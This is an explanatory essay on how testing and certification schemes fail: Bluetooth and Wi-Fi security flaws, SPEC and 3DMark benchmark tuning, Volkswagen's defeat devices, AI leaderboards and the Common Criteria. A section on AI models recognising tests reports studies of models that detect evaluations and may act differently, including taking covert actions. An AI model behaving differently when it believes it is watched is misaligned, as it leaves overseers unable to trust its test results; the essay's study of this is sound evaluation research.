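In February 2020, ASSET Group (2020), a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, disclosed 12 flaws in software for Bluetooth Low Energy, the version of Bluetooth for devices with small batteries. The team named the flaws SweynTooth and found them in software from seven chip makers, including Texas Instruments and NXP. It added five more flaws in July, and the two lists together cover 16 chips or chip families.

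*SweynTooth* (Garbelini, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for fuzzing, which means sending a device large numbers of abnormal messages to see whether it misbehaves. The tool tracks how far a connection has progressed, so it can send each wrong message at a chosen stage. Chips from Cypress and NXP stopped communicating properly if just one field in a message was zero. On a Fitbit Inspire, this attack blocked Bluetooth for about 27 seconds, until the device restarted. Another flaw crashed an August smart lock, and others let an attacker bypass Bluetooth's security entirely.

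The affected chips appeared in about 480 product listings, including some for medical devices. That count is only a rough guide to how many products are at risk, because one listing can cover several products and some products handle a failed connection safely. The team tested five products, none of them medical. Outsiders would now find the count harder to repeat, because under Bluetooth SIG's 2025 rules only members can see which design a listed product includes.

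BrakTooth followed in August 2021. ASSET Group (2021) tested 13 devices from 11 vendors, all using Bluetooth Classic, the older version found in headphones and laptops. All 13 had at least one of the 16 new flaws, and their chips appeared in 1,423 listings. An attacker needed a cheap circuit board and didn't have to pair with the target first. Most of the flaws made devices crash or stop accepting connections. The worst let the team run commands on the ESP32, a chip common in smart-home and industrial equipment, and erase its stored data.

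The SweynTooth team reported that all the affected chip makers' software packages had gone through Bluetooth's certification process, and it called for more basic tests. *Embedded Computing Design*'s *BrakTooth Bluetooth Vulnerability Crashes Devices, Reveals Need for IoT Device Testing* (2021) argued instead that the companies selling connected devices, not Bluetooth SIG, are responsible for security. That argument has some merit, because the declared purpose of qualification is interoperability and the maker promises compliance. But some of the faults were plain violations of the specification, which conformance tests are meant to catch. The specification allows values from 5 to 16 for one setting in a connection request, yet every SweynTooth device accepted values below 5. Every BrakTooth device accepted control messages longer than the specification allows.

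More laboratory testing could have caught these violations if someone had written tests for them. A test that sends a 4 instead of a 5 takes seconds. Repeating the existing test plan in a laboratory would not have caught them. Under the 2025 Bluetooth rules, accredited facilities already have to test the layers that contained all 16 BrakTooth flaws, so an independent tester doesn't help much if the plan consists mostly of correct messages.

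Other flaws would have required better tools to catch. BrakTooth attacks send messages in the wrong order, repeat them hundreds of times or cut them short. Bluetooth's official test mode allows only a few of the relevant procedures, and the researchers found that even large chip makers had to borrow the team's exact equipment to reproduce the attacks. The makers had reproduced the SweynTooth attacks with their own tools.

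### When the standard is the problem

The team thinks a gap in the specification also contributed to three of the SweynTooth flaws. The specification didn't explain what a device should do if encryption started in the middle of pairing, so chip makers each decided for themselves, and laboratories had no rule to test against. The specification also covered the handling of malformed messages in less than a page.

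Wi-Fi had a clearer case in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven disclosed KRACK (key reinstallation attacks). The attack affected WPA2, the security protocol Wi-Fi usually used at the time. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. The third message sometimes gets lost, so the standard requires the router to resend it. An attacker could force the router to do this, which made the phone reinstall the same key and restart its packet counter. The phone then encrypted different packets in the same way. Kudelski Security's *Key Reinstallation Attacks KRACK affecting WPA protocol advisory* (2017) explains that attackers could then read traffic and sometimes insert their own, although they couldn't learn the Wi-Fi password.

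Vanhoef and Piessens found that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some form of the KRACK attack. An announcement posted on TechPowerUp said the weakness was in the standard itself and warned that any correct implementation of WPA2 was probably affected. Wi-Fi Alliance instead described vulnerabilities in "some Wi-Fi devices". If the standard is wrong, a laboratory that tests conformance perfectly will approve vulnerable products and might even reject safer ones. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored the repeated third message, contrary to the standard, which protected them from the main form of KRACK, though not from a related one.

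An interoperability test would not have found the problem either, because it can't distinguish a vulnerable device from a repaired one. Wi-Fi Alliance assured users that patched and unpatched devices would continue to work well together.

In 2021 Vanhoef disclosed FragAttacks, a set of flaws in how Wi-Fi splits and combines packets. He tested more than 75 devices and found at least one flaw in every one. Some flaws were mistakes in particular products, but three were in the standard, and the oldest dated from 1997. All 13 Bluetooth devices tested in BrakTooth were also vulnerable, so by this crude measure laboratory-tested Wi-Fi products did no better than declared Bluetooth products. However, the researchers looked for different flaws in different technologies, so the results don't show which certification system misses more faults.

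Certification could have prevented one of the FragAttacks flaws, because the flaw was already known. A Wi-Fi packet carries a flag that tells the receiver whether it contains several smaller packets. The standard didn't fully protect this flag, so an attacker could change it and make the receiver misread the contents. IEEE members noticed the weakness in 2007, but companies were already selling products that followed a draft of the standard. To keep those products working, IEEE made the protection optional, and in 2020 none of the devices that Vanhoef tested supported it. Wi-Fi Alliance could have required the protection for certification, as it did with WPA3, the successor to WPA2, which all newly certified devices had to support from July 2020.

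### A property that nobody measured

In 2019, Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen disclosed Dragonblood, a group of attacks on WPA3's login procedure. With some settings, the number of steps a device took to process a password depended on the password, so an attacker could time the process to narrow down the password. Both devices would still exchange the correct messages and log in successfully, so an ordinary test would not reveal the leak. To find it, a laboratory would have had to time the calculation for many passwords and look for a pattern.

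Wi-Fi Alliance said that Dragonblood affected a limited number of early products, and it added tests to WPA3 certification. Vanhoef and Ronen later found a similar leak in a setting that the Alliance's private guidance had described as safe. Buyers may not realise how narrow the tests are. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Are Wi-Fi CERTIFIED products protected by security?* says that buying only certified products is the one way to be sure of "the latest security standards", a claim that can be true even when the latest standard has a flaw.

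### How new tests reach old products

Once researchers have published an attack, a laboratory can usually test for it. In October 2017, Wi-Fi Alliance required its laboratories to test for KRACK and gave members a tool to detect the flaw. Its security notice, *セキュリティ最新情報* (2017), added that the industry was considering whether the standard needed clearer guidance. *Trademark of the Wi-Fi Alliance*, a web page from the test laboratory cetecom advanced, lists detection of KRACK and FragAttacks among the basic certification tests.

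Bluetooth SIG has also responded to a flaw in its standard. In 2019 researchers disclosed KNOB, an attack that could make two Bluetooth Classic devices agree on an encryption key only one byte long. Bluetooth SIG changed the specification to recommend at least seven bytes and said it would test for that minimum. Its response to SweynTooth and BrakTooth is harder to trace. ASSET Group repeated its complaint about the lack of basic security tests when it published BrakTooth, 18 months after SweynTooth.

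As at Khronos, products that have already passed keep the logo when a new test is added, so an old router can stay certified without ever passing the KRACK test. Bluetooth's inheritance rules also allow old chips in new products. Qualcomm told the BrakTooth researchers that it had fixed one of the flaws in 2011, in later versions of the CSR8811 chip. Ten years later, companies were still registering new products with the old version, which Qualcomm had no plan to fix.

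## Benchmarks from SPEC to AI leaderboards: tuning to the test

A Bluetooth headset either passes a conformance test or fails it, and its maker gains little by passing by a wide margin. A benchmark gives a score, such as the time a computer takes to compress a file. Because buyers compare scores, every maker has a reason to keep improving its own. Some changes that improve a score also make the product better for its owner, while others only improve its results on the test. Organisations that run benchmarks have tried for decades to write rules that separate the two, and people who test AI models now need such rules too.

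### SPEC's rules for processors

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium of computer companies, universities and other organisations, publishes collections of benchmarks, which are programs for comparing the speed of computers. Its newest collection for processors, CPU 2026, contains 52 benchmarks, supplied as source code that testers generally can't modify. The tester chooses a computer and a compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC's tools then build the programs, check the answers and measure the time. To limit the effect of random variation, the tools run each benchmark three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run.

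A better compiler can make the same program run much faster on the same chip, so SPEC has rules for compilers too. For a "base" score, the tester must use the same compiler optimisations for every program in a suite, as an owner with no time to tune each one would. For a "peak" score, the tester can tune each program separately.

SPEC requires anyone who publishes a score to disclose the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. Every component must be on sale within three months, so a company can't use a compiler that customers will never receive. SPEC openly assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor. It relies on competitors being able to buy the same computer and repeat the test.

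According to SPEC's policy document, a committee of members also reviews new results, typically for two weeks, before SPEC puts them on its web site. The chair assigns at least one reviewer to each result, preferably from a company that didn't supply any technology that affects the score. Khronos has no such rule for graphics drivers. SPEC can also hold a result until the committee settles a question about the rules, whereas a graphics driver passes if no one objects in time.

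Non-members usually pay $500 per result, according to SPEC's *Submitting OSG Benchmark Results*. However, review is optional for the processor benchmarks, so a company can publish a score on its own. Any SPEC member can then demand the raw data, which the company must supply within ten working days.

The hardest rule to apply concerns what SPEC calls a "benchmark special", an optimisation so narrowly tuned to a benchmark that it can't reasonably be expected to help independent programs. Suppose a compiler team studies a benchmark that sorts customer records and finds a faster way to sort. Many other programs benefit if the compiler uses the new method for any long list, but almost none do if it uses the method only for lists with exactly the benchmark's layout.

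SPEC's 2026 rules include a procedure for deciding such cases. An optimisation is a benchmark special if it recognises the benchmark by SPEC-specific details such as its name, if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark, or if the compiler contains part of the benchmark's code or data. A company can defend an optimisation by showing that it makes at least one independently written, real-world program more than 1.75% faster, based on the median of ten runs with the optimisation on and ten with it off. If neither side proves its case, or both do, the committee considers less definite evidence, such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation would plausibly occur elsewhere.

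The 1.75% threshold is easy to apply but low. An optimisation could double the speed of a benchmark, speed up one real program by 2% and still pass that part of the procedure. But requiring equal gains in other programs would be too strict, because even a legitimate optimisation helps some programs far more than others.

### Intel's compiler

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to many results for its previous collection, CPU 2017. SPEC had ruled that an Intel compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into formats such as web pages. SPEC judged that the optimisation had narrow applicability and said it would stop publishing results that used it.

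SPEC gave no total in the note. ServeTheHome, a website about servers, published an early count in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. A day later, its *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* raised the figure to over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put it at more than 2,600. The usual figure of 2,600 is therefore a count by journalists, although the three counts are consistent.

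Tom's Hardware, citing the technology site Phoronix, reports that the optimisation could raise the overall score for integer programs by 9%. That is a large effect for a change to one program out of ten, because the overall score is a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If only xalancbmk gained, it would have to run 1.09^10, or about 2.4, times as fast to produce that increase. One of the marked results, which SPEC (2023) published for an xFusion server, has an overall score of 282 and a xalancbmk score of 449. Halving the xalancbmk score would lower the overall score only to about 263.

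ServeTheHome compared two servers whose processors had nearly identical cores. The newer server had faster processors, but its tester used a compiler version without the optimisation. The newer server beat the older one on nine of the ten programs but was clearly slower on xalancbmk.

Intel's optimisation may have had some use outside the benchmark. The benchmark is based on real software, and a reader of ServeTheHome's article suggested that other document converters might contain similar code. Under the 2026 rules, a compiler maker could support that argument by finding such a program and measuring the gain.

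SPEC's reviewers had no easy way to notice the problem. xFusion disclosed the compiler, its version and its settings, but these don't show everything a compiler does. xFusion may not have known either, since server makers commonly use the chip maker's compiler. Disclosure was more useful afterwards, because the compiler version listed on every result page makes it possible to find the affected results years later.

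When a published result breaks the rules, SPEC normally replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant. But it left xFusion's score of 282 on the page "for historical reference". This seems fair to server makers who disclosed what SPEC asked for, though it is less helpful to a buyer who finds the score in an old brochure without the note. Intel had already dropped the optimisation from the compiler version that testers mostly used for its next generation of server processors, so the warning came too late for many purchases.

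### Drivers and cars that recognised a test

Futuremark, a Finnish company, depended much more heavily on the companies it tested. Its 3DMark03 program measured how fast a graphics card could draw a series of game-like scenes. Futuremark also sold memberships to companies in the industry, and members received a version that let them move the camera freely. In 2003, some members did this while testing NVIDIA cards and found parts of the scenes missing or smeared.

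Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), published on 23 May, identifies eight ways in which NVIDIA's driver recognised parts of the benchmark. In several cases, the driver did less work than the program had requested. In one scene, for example, it cut off the sky just outside the normal camera's view.

Futuremark changed its code in trivial ways that left the workload the same, such as swapping two storage locations. NVIDIA's driver no longer recognised the program, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell by 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is the difference as a percentage of the new score. A card from ATI, NVIDIA's main competitor, lost 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene, so Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had recognised that scene.

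Like the GLFuzz tests of graphics compilers, the method changes something that shouldn't affect a product that works as claimed. It gave Futuremark strong evidence without access to NVIDIA's source code.

Ten days later, Futuremark softened its verdict. In a joint statement reproduced in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003), it called the driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". According to The Register's *FutureMark* (2003), the technical argument for this change was that NVIDIA and ATI chips calculated with different levels of precision, so a program written in one generic way might not reflect how each chip could perform in a game written for it. That argument might justify replacing some of the benchmark's code with a version better suited to the chip, but it doesn't justify leaving out the sky outside the test camera's view.

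Futuremark withdrew the accusation but stood by its measurements. The Register suspected commercial pressure. Graphics companies helped to pay for 3DMark through the membership programme, and NVIDIA had left the programme earlier that year. In The Register's view, Futuremark had tacitly admitted that it couldn't risk antagonising a company of NVIDIA's size. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the new wording came from the technical discussions and how much from fear of a dispute.

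The patch didn't work for long either. Tom's Hardware found the optimisations active again in a later NVIDIA driver. On the patched benchmark, the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 4,729 with the old driver and 5,715 with the new one, though some of the increase may have come from genuine improvements.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also had software that detected when they were being tested, with worse consequences. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software turned the pollution controls fully on only during official emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Repeating the official test would only have produced another pass. The first strong evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who drove the cars on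 ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

### MLPerf and AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs two AI benchmarks that guard against tuning in different ways. MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so it is close to SPEC's work. Its rules for running models forbid "benchmark detection", in which a system recognises the benchmark and behaves differently, and optimisations that exploit the particular test inputs. Companies must share the code they used, and participants in the same round review each other's results.

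MLPerf checks for violations of the ban with audit tests, which companies run themselves before they submit. One test saves a random sample of answers while the system is running at full speed and compares them with answers from a separate accuracy run, which should match. Another repeats a single input many times to see whether the system becomes suspiciously fast. A third changes the random numbers that determine the choice and order of inputs, which should have little effect on speed. MLPerf can also select a submission for a deeper audit, at random or because the reviewers want a closer look.

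Like Futuremark's patch, these tests change details that shouldn't matter to the result. This works well for speed benchmarks but would be less conclusive for a model's behaviour, because a language model may answer a reworded question differently even if nobody has tuned it to the original.

AILuminate tests how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, used about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons set aside half for practice and kept the other half hidden for the official test. It also withheld the AI system used to evaluate the answers, so developers couldn't tune their models to it.

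Having two sets lets developers practise on the same kinds of question without seeing the official ones. If a model did much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, that would suggest it had learned specific answers. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the hidden prompts might be more difficult. It also wouldn't rule out tuning to the style both sets share.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

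Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers often advertise their models' places on the resulting leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Arena had let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

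A model's score depends on how much voters like it, but also on luck, because different visitors ask different questions. The highest-scoring of many versions probably had better luck than most. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, roughly 20 points either way for each score, but four other models ranked between the copies. A company that published only the better score could have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

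Arena initially replied that it published a score only for the model the developer released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this missed the main point, because a developer could test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. In a longer response, Arena argued that votes cast after release quickly remove the bias. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It also said it would mark a score as "provisional" if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

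New votes correct for luck, since a lucky version is unlikely to be equally lucky twice. But if one of the 27 versions really is better at pleasing Arena's visitors, perhaps because it is more cheerful, it will keep its lead after any number of new votes, even if it is no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules, under which Arena would permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, for example three.

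Selection matters even more if a model must pass a test before its release. If an unfit model has a probability p of passing by luck, it fails all of k independent tries with probability (1 − p)^k, so it passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5% and the developer tries 27 versions, as Meta did, that probability is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%.

| Unfit versions tested | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that a version chosen from those that passed also passes a fresh test |
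|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 2% |
| 27 | 75% | 3.7% |

A test that wrongly passes one unfit model in twenty is weak protection if the developer can keep trying. To keep the overall risk of a wrong pass at 5% over 27 tries, each test would have to pass an unfit model less than 0.2% of the time. It is probably easier to retest the chosen version with new questions.

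These figures assume that the tries are independent. Versions of the same model share many weaknesses, and if they all face the same questions they will tend to pass or fail together. The real probability would then be lower than 75%.

Retries cause less trouble in Wi-Fi certification and SPEC benchmarking because luck matters less. Makers of Wi-Fi products can resubmit a failed product as often as they like, but they normally have to fix something before it passes. In xFusion's SPEC result, the three runs of each program differed by less than 1%, so a tester who ran the whole suite 27 times and published the best result would gain very little. How much a score varies by chance therefore largely determines whether a scheme needs to limit submissions.

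### A coding test that wore out

A public test can also lose its value when each developer submits only one model. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers widely used it to show how well their models could program.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the original bug reports and repairs were on the public web, where AI developers collect much of their training data.

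OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese version of the announcement, reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore investigated whether the remaining problems were hard or faulty. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4% of those, the automated tests rejected repairs that worked.

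At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty (0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.16). A model that fixed these bugs in its own way could fail, while one that remembered the original fix would pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could reflect better memory rather than better programming. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

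OpenAI had good reason to check, because tracking such abilities is part of its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks from its models. In a conformance scheme, a manufacturer would usually expose a faulty test by challenging it, as graphics companies do under Khronos' waiver rules. Developers had less reason to complain about SWE-bench Verified while their scores were still rising.

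### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. If the model then behaves differently when tested, its results may be a poor guide to its behaviour with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of ordinary use, including both conversations and longer tasks. A model read each record and answered several questions about it, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

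The main measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the measure compares pairs, 0.89 doesn't mean that Opus recognised 89% of tests. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best among that company's tested models. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well be better at this too.

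Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, every model rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like ordinary use than records from other models. A researcher who collected real conversations from one company's model and tests from another's could therefore mistake a difference in style for recognition of the test. Questions that worked well for one model also sometimes worked badly for another.

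Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. There is also evidence that models notice tests without being asked. According to Anthropic figures they cite, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was probably being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting such remarks can miss models that recognise a test but don't mention it.

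Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a similar change had at most a small effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore doesn't show that a model's test results are false.

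The error could also go in either direction. A model might behave unusually well because it thinks someone is watching, or unusually badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. An evaluator who doesn't know which happened can't simply adjust the result.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator was probably right to decline, just as a laboratory shouldn't issue a report when the product has disturbed its instruments, even though this may displease the client paying for the report.

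MLPerf's ban on benchmark detection would be hard to enforce for language models. MLPerf reviewers can search submitted code for instructions that identify the benchmark, but a language model's ability to recognize a test may be encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have had some success adjusting a model's internal activity so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users, but they had deliberately trained that model to behave differently in tests. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

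### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it prevents or reveals | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Preparation for particular questions | Outsiders can't check the test or repeat it |
| Fresh tests | Memorised answers and lucky winners | Experts must keep writing and checking questions, and scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Disclosure | Undeclared settings and unpublished failures | Companies reveal trade secrets, and someone has to read the material |
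| Audit | False statements and special behaviour during tests | Skilled staff, access to the product and funding that the tested company can't threaten |
| Limits on submissions | Repeated attempts until one succeeds | Honest developers get less feedback, and the tester must identify all of a company's entries |

Test questions are harder to keep secret for AI than for most products. A laboratory can test a router in a locked room, but many AI models run only on their developers' computers, so the developer receives every question. Singh and colleagues point out that such developers can collect all the prompts their models receive on Chatbot Arena. A hidden prompt may therefore no longer be secret from the developer after one official test. A tester could require the developer not to keep the prompts, but would have to trust it to comply. The tester could also run the model on computers that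 the developer can't monitor, if the developer hands over the model.

Secret tests also prevent outside checks like those Khronos made possible by publishing its test suite. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, contamination would have been less likely, but outsiders couldn't have found the faulty problems. A tester can allow some outside checking by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

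Developers can tune a model to a test even when the test keeps adding new questions from the same source. Visitors can ask Chatbot Arena anything, but Singh and colleagues found that some prompts in one month were identical or nearly identical to prompts from earlier months. They then trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% of the training examples increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, but helped little on other tasks.

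Writing good new questions is also expensive. For cryptographic algorithms, a server can generate new inputs for each test and calculate the correct answers. But to test how an AI responds to a person who hints at a plan to hurt someone, experts have to write the prompt and decide which answers would be acceptable, because a server can't calculate that.

Disclosure takes the tester relatively little effort and is most useful when it includes failures. Suppose a developer reports that one version of its model passed a safety test with a 5% chance of error. A reader who learns that 26 other versions failed should trust that pass much less. SPEC's full disclosure covers the published run but would not reveal earlier unpublished attempts.

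An audit can examine results more closely, but Futuremark's experience shows the risk of depending on the companies being audited. MLPerf keeps costs down by making companies run routine audit tests themselves and inspecting only a few submissions in detail. Random selection helps because a company can't know in advance whether its submission will be inspected.

A model can still detect that it is being tested when the test is secret and entirely new. One response is to build tests from records of real use, much as the West Virginia researchers took their measurements on the road. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last answer and having a new model write another. This makes the test more realistic, but the tester needs access to users' conversations, which can contain medical details, business secrets and other things users didn't expect an auditor to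 read.

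## Common Criteria: who sets the scope and who tests

Since the 1990s, the Common Criteria has been the main shared scheme that governments with secrets on computers use to find out whether an attacker could get in. Benchmarks measure only how well a product works when nobody is attacking it. Under the Common Criteria, the product's maker chooses a commercial laboratory and pays it to do the evaluation. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. An earlier American scheme put the user in charge of testing, with government engineers evaluating the computers the government was going to rely on.

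### How the maker became the laboratory's client

In 1967 the US Defense Department formed a task force on the new problem of protecting secrets on a computer that many people shared from separate terminals. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is known as the Ware Report after the group's chairman, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The task force thought existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not an open system, with uncleared users and unprotected lines.

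The task force also wanted experts to certify each system that handled secrets. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, quote its rules. The experts would act for the "Responsible Authority", meaning the head of the agency that had to run the system safely, and the authority would decide how long and how thoroughly they should look. Certification had three stages:

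- In design certification, experts test whether the safeguards in the hardware and software work and are sufficient together. Later copies of the same design need only a check that the safeguards are present and working.
- In installation certification, experts check the equipment in the place where people will use it, including its communication lines and the way the organisation runs it.
- In recertification, experts repeat some of this work periodically, as circumstances require.

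The task force suggested giving the work either to an existing body such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, or to a new agency that a contractor would staff, so the inspectors didn't have to be government employees. Either body would have worked on behalf of the people who had to keep the secrets.

The NSA got the job of evaluating systems. Its standard, nicknamed the Orange Book, graded them from C1 (lowest) to A1 (highest), and the grade determined which secrets could be kept on the same machine. According to the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a government user would request an evaluation, NSA staff would take two or three years to complete it, and taxpayers would pay. Products were obsolete by the time they reached the approved list. Few people bought them, so prices stayed high.

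European governments instead licensed commercial laboratories, and the maker hired one of them. Anderson calls this "a pernicious innovation" because makers began looking for the laboratory that would give them the least trouble, but it meant the government didn't have to employ all the testers. In January 1996, according to Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*, the United States, Canada and four European countries released the Common Criteria to replace their separate standards. They adopted the European arrangement for all but the highest levels of evaluation.

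The Orange Book was about keeping classified information from the wrong people, while the Common Criteria let makers and buyers write security requirements for almost any product. Laboratories have since used them for smart cards, voting machines and electronic tags that record when a household's rubbish bin was last emptied. Somebody therefore has to decide what "secure" should mean for each product.

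### One operating system's route to a certificate

Microsoft's Windows 2000 went through the full process under the US certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and the standards agency NIST ran together. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) lists three other participants: Microsoft, which paid; SAIC, the commercial laboratory; and the Aerospace Corporation, whose staff reviewed SAIC's work for NIAP.

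The parties first had to agree on the Target of Evaluation, the part of the product that the evaluation covers. The target was three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one other patch, running on specific Intel-compatible computers.

Microsoft then set out its claims in a Security Target, which describes the threats the product should resist, the functions that resist them, and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives typical assumptions, such as that the product sits in a secure area or that its operators have had suitable training. Evaluators don't test these assumptions, and the buyer has to make sure they hold.

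A maker can write a Security Target from scratch or base it on a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for a class of products. Microsoft used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which had replaced the Orange Book's C2 grade for operating systems. It also claimed some functions that the profile didn't require, such as file encryption.

SAIC received Microsoft's design documents, test plans and test results. Its staff installed Windows in five configurations, such as a stand-alone workstation and a server on a network, and ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on each. They ran each manual test on only one configuration. They also wrote their own tests where they thought Microsoft's were missing or too weak.

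NIAP's reviewers attended meetings, read successive drafts and examined some of the evidence. They also had to settle disagreements about the requirements. The profile described two ways to manage a security log, which were to record everything and search it later or to record only selected events. It required both if read strictly, and Windows did only the first. NIAP ruled that the profile's writers had meant to accept either one, but that the standard format had no way to express "or". The profile also required tests of the hardware underneath the product. Microsoft and SAIC argued that this didn't apply because the hardware was part of the Target of Evaluation, and NIAP eventually agreed.

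Both rulings are defensible, but in each case the laboratory had sided with its client, and the government reviewer was the only participant who could refuse. NIAP at least published its reasons, so buyers could disagree with them.

In October 2002 NIAP issued the certificate at level EAL4, with an addition for Microsoft's procedures for fixing flaws. According to the report, the certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. By that October, Microsoft was already selling the next version, Windows XP, whose evaluation had only begun.

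### What the levels grade

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a grade for how deeply the evaluators examined a product. The names below come from Young's university lecture *Common Criteria Evaluations*, and the counts come from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a magazine article that broke down a list of 186 validated products.

| Level | Name | Products in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 5 |
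| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 90 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 2 |

At EAL1, evaluators mainly check that the security functions work. By EAL4 they also study the detailed design. From EAL5 upwards the maker must describe the design in increasingly mathematical terms, including formal proofs about key parts at EAL7. A company can't easily add such proofs to a finished product, so Microsoft's *Overview* of its certification presents EAL4 as the highest sensible level for ordinary commercial software.

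None of this grades the strength of the product. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives the deliberately silly example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. Shapiro could write a program that very reliably paints it red and have a laboratory evaluate it at EAL4. The certificate would be genuine, but the program would be useless to that customer. A higher level is better evidence only if the two products being compared make the same claims and the buyer needs what they claim.

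Deeper examination costs more and takes longer. Young's undated slides put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Sun and colleagues cite a more recent average of $250,000 and six months to a year. Microsoft (2002) called its own effort a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment".

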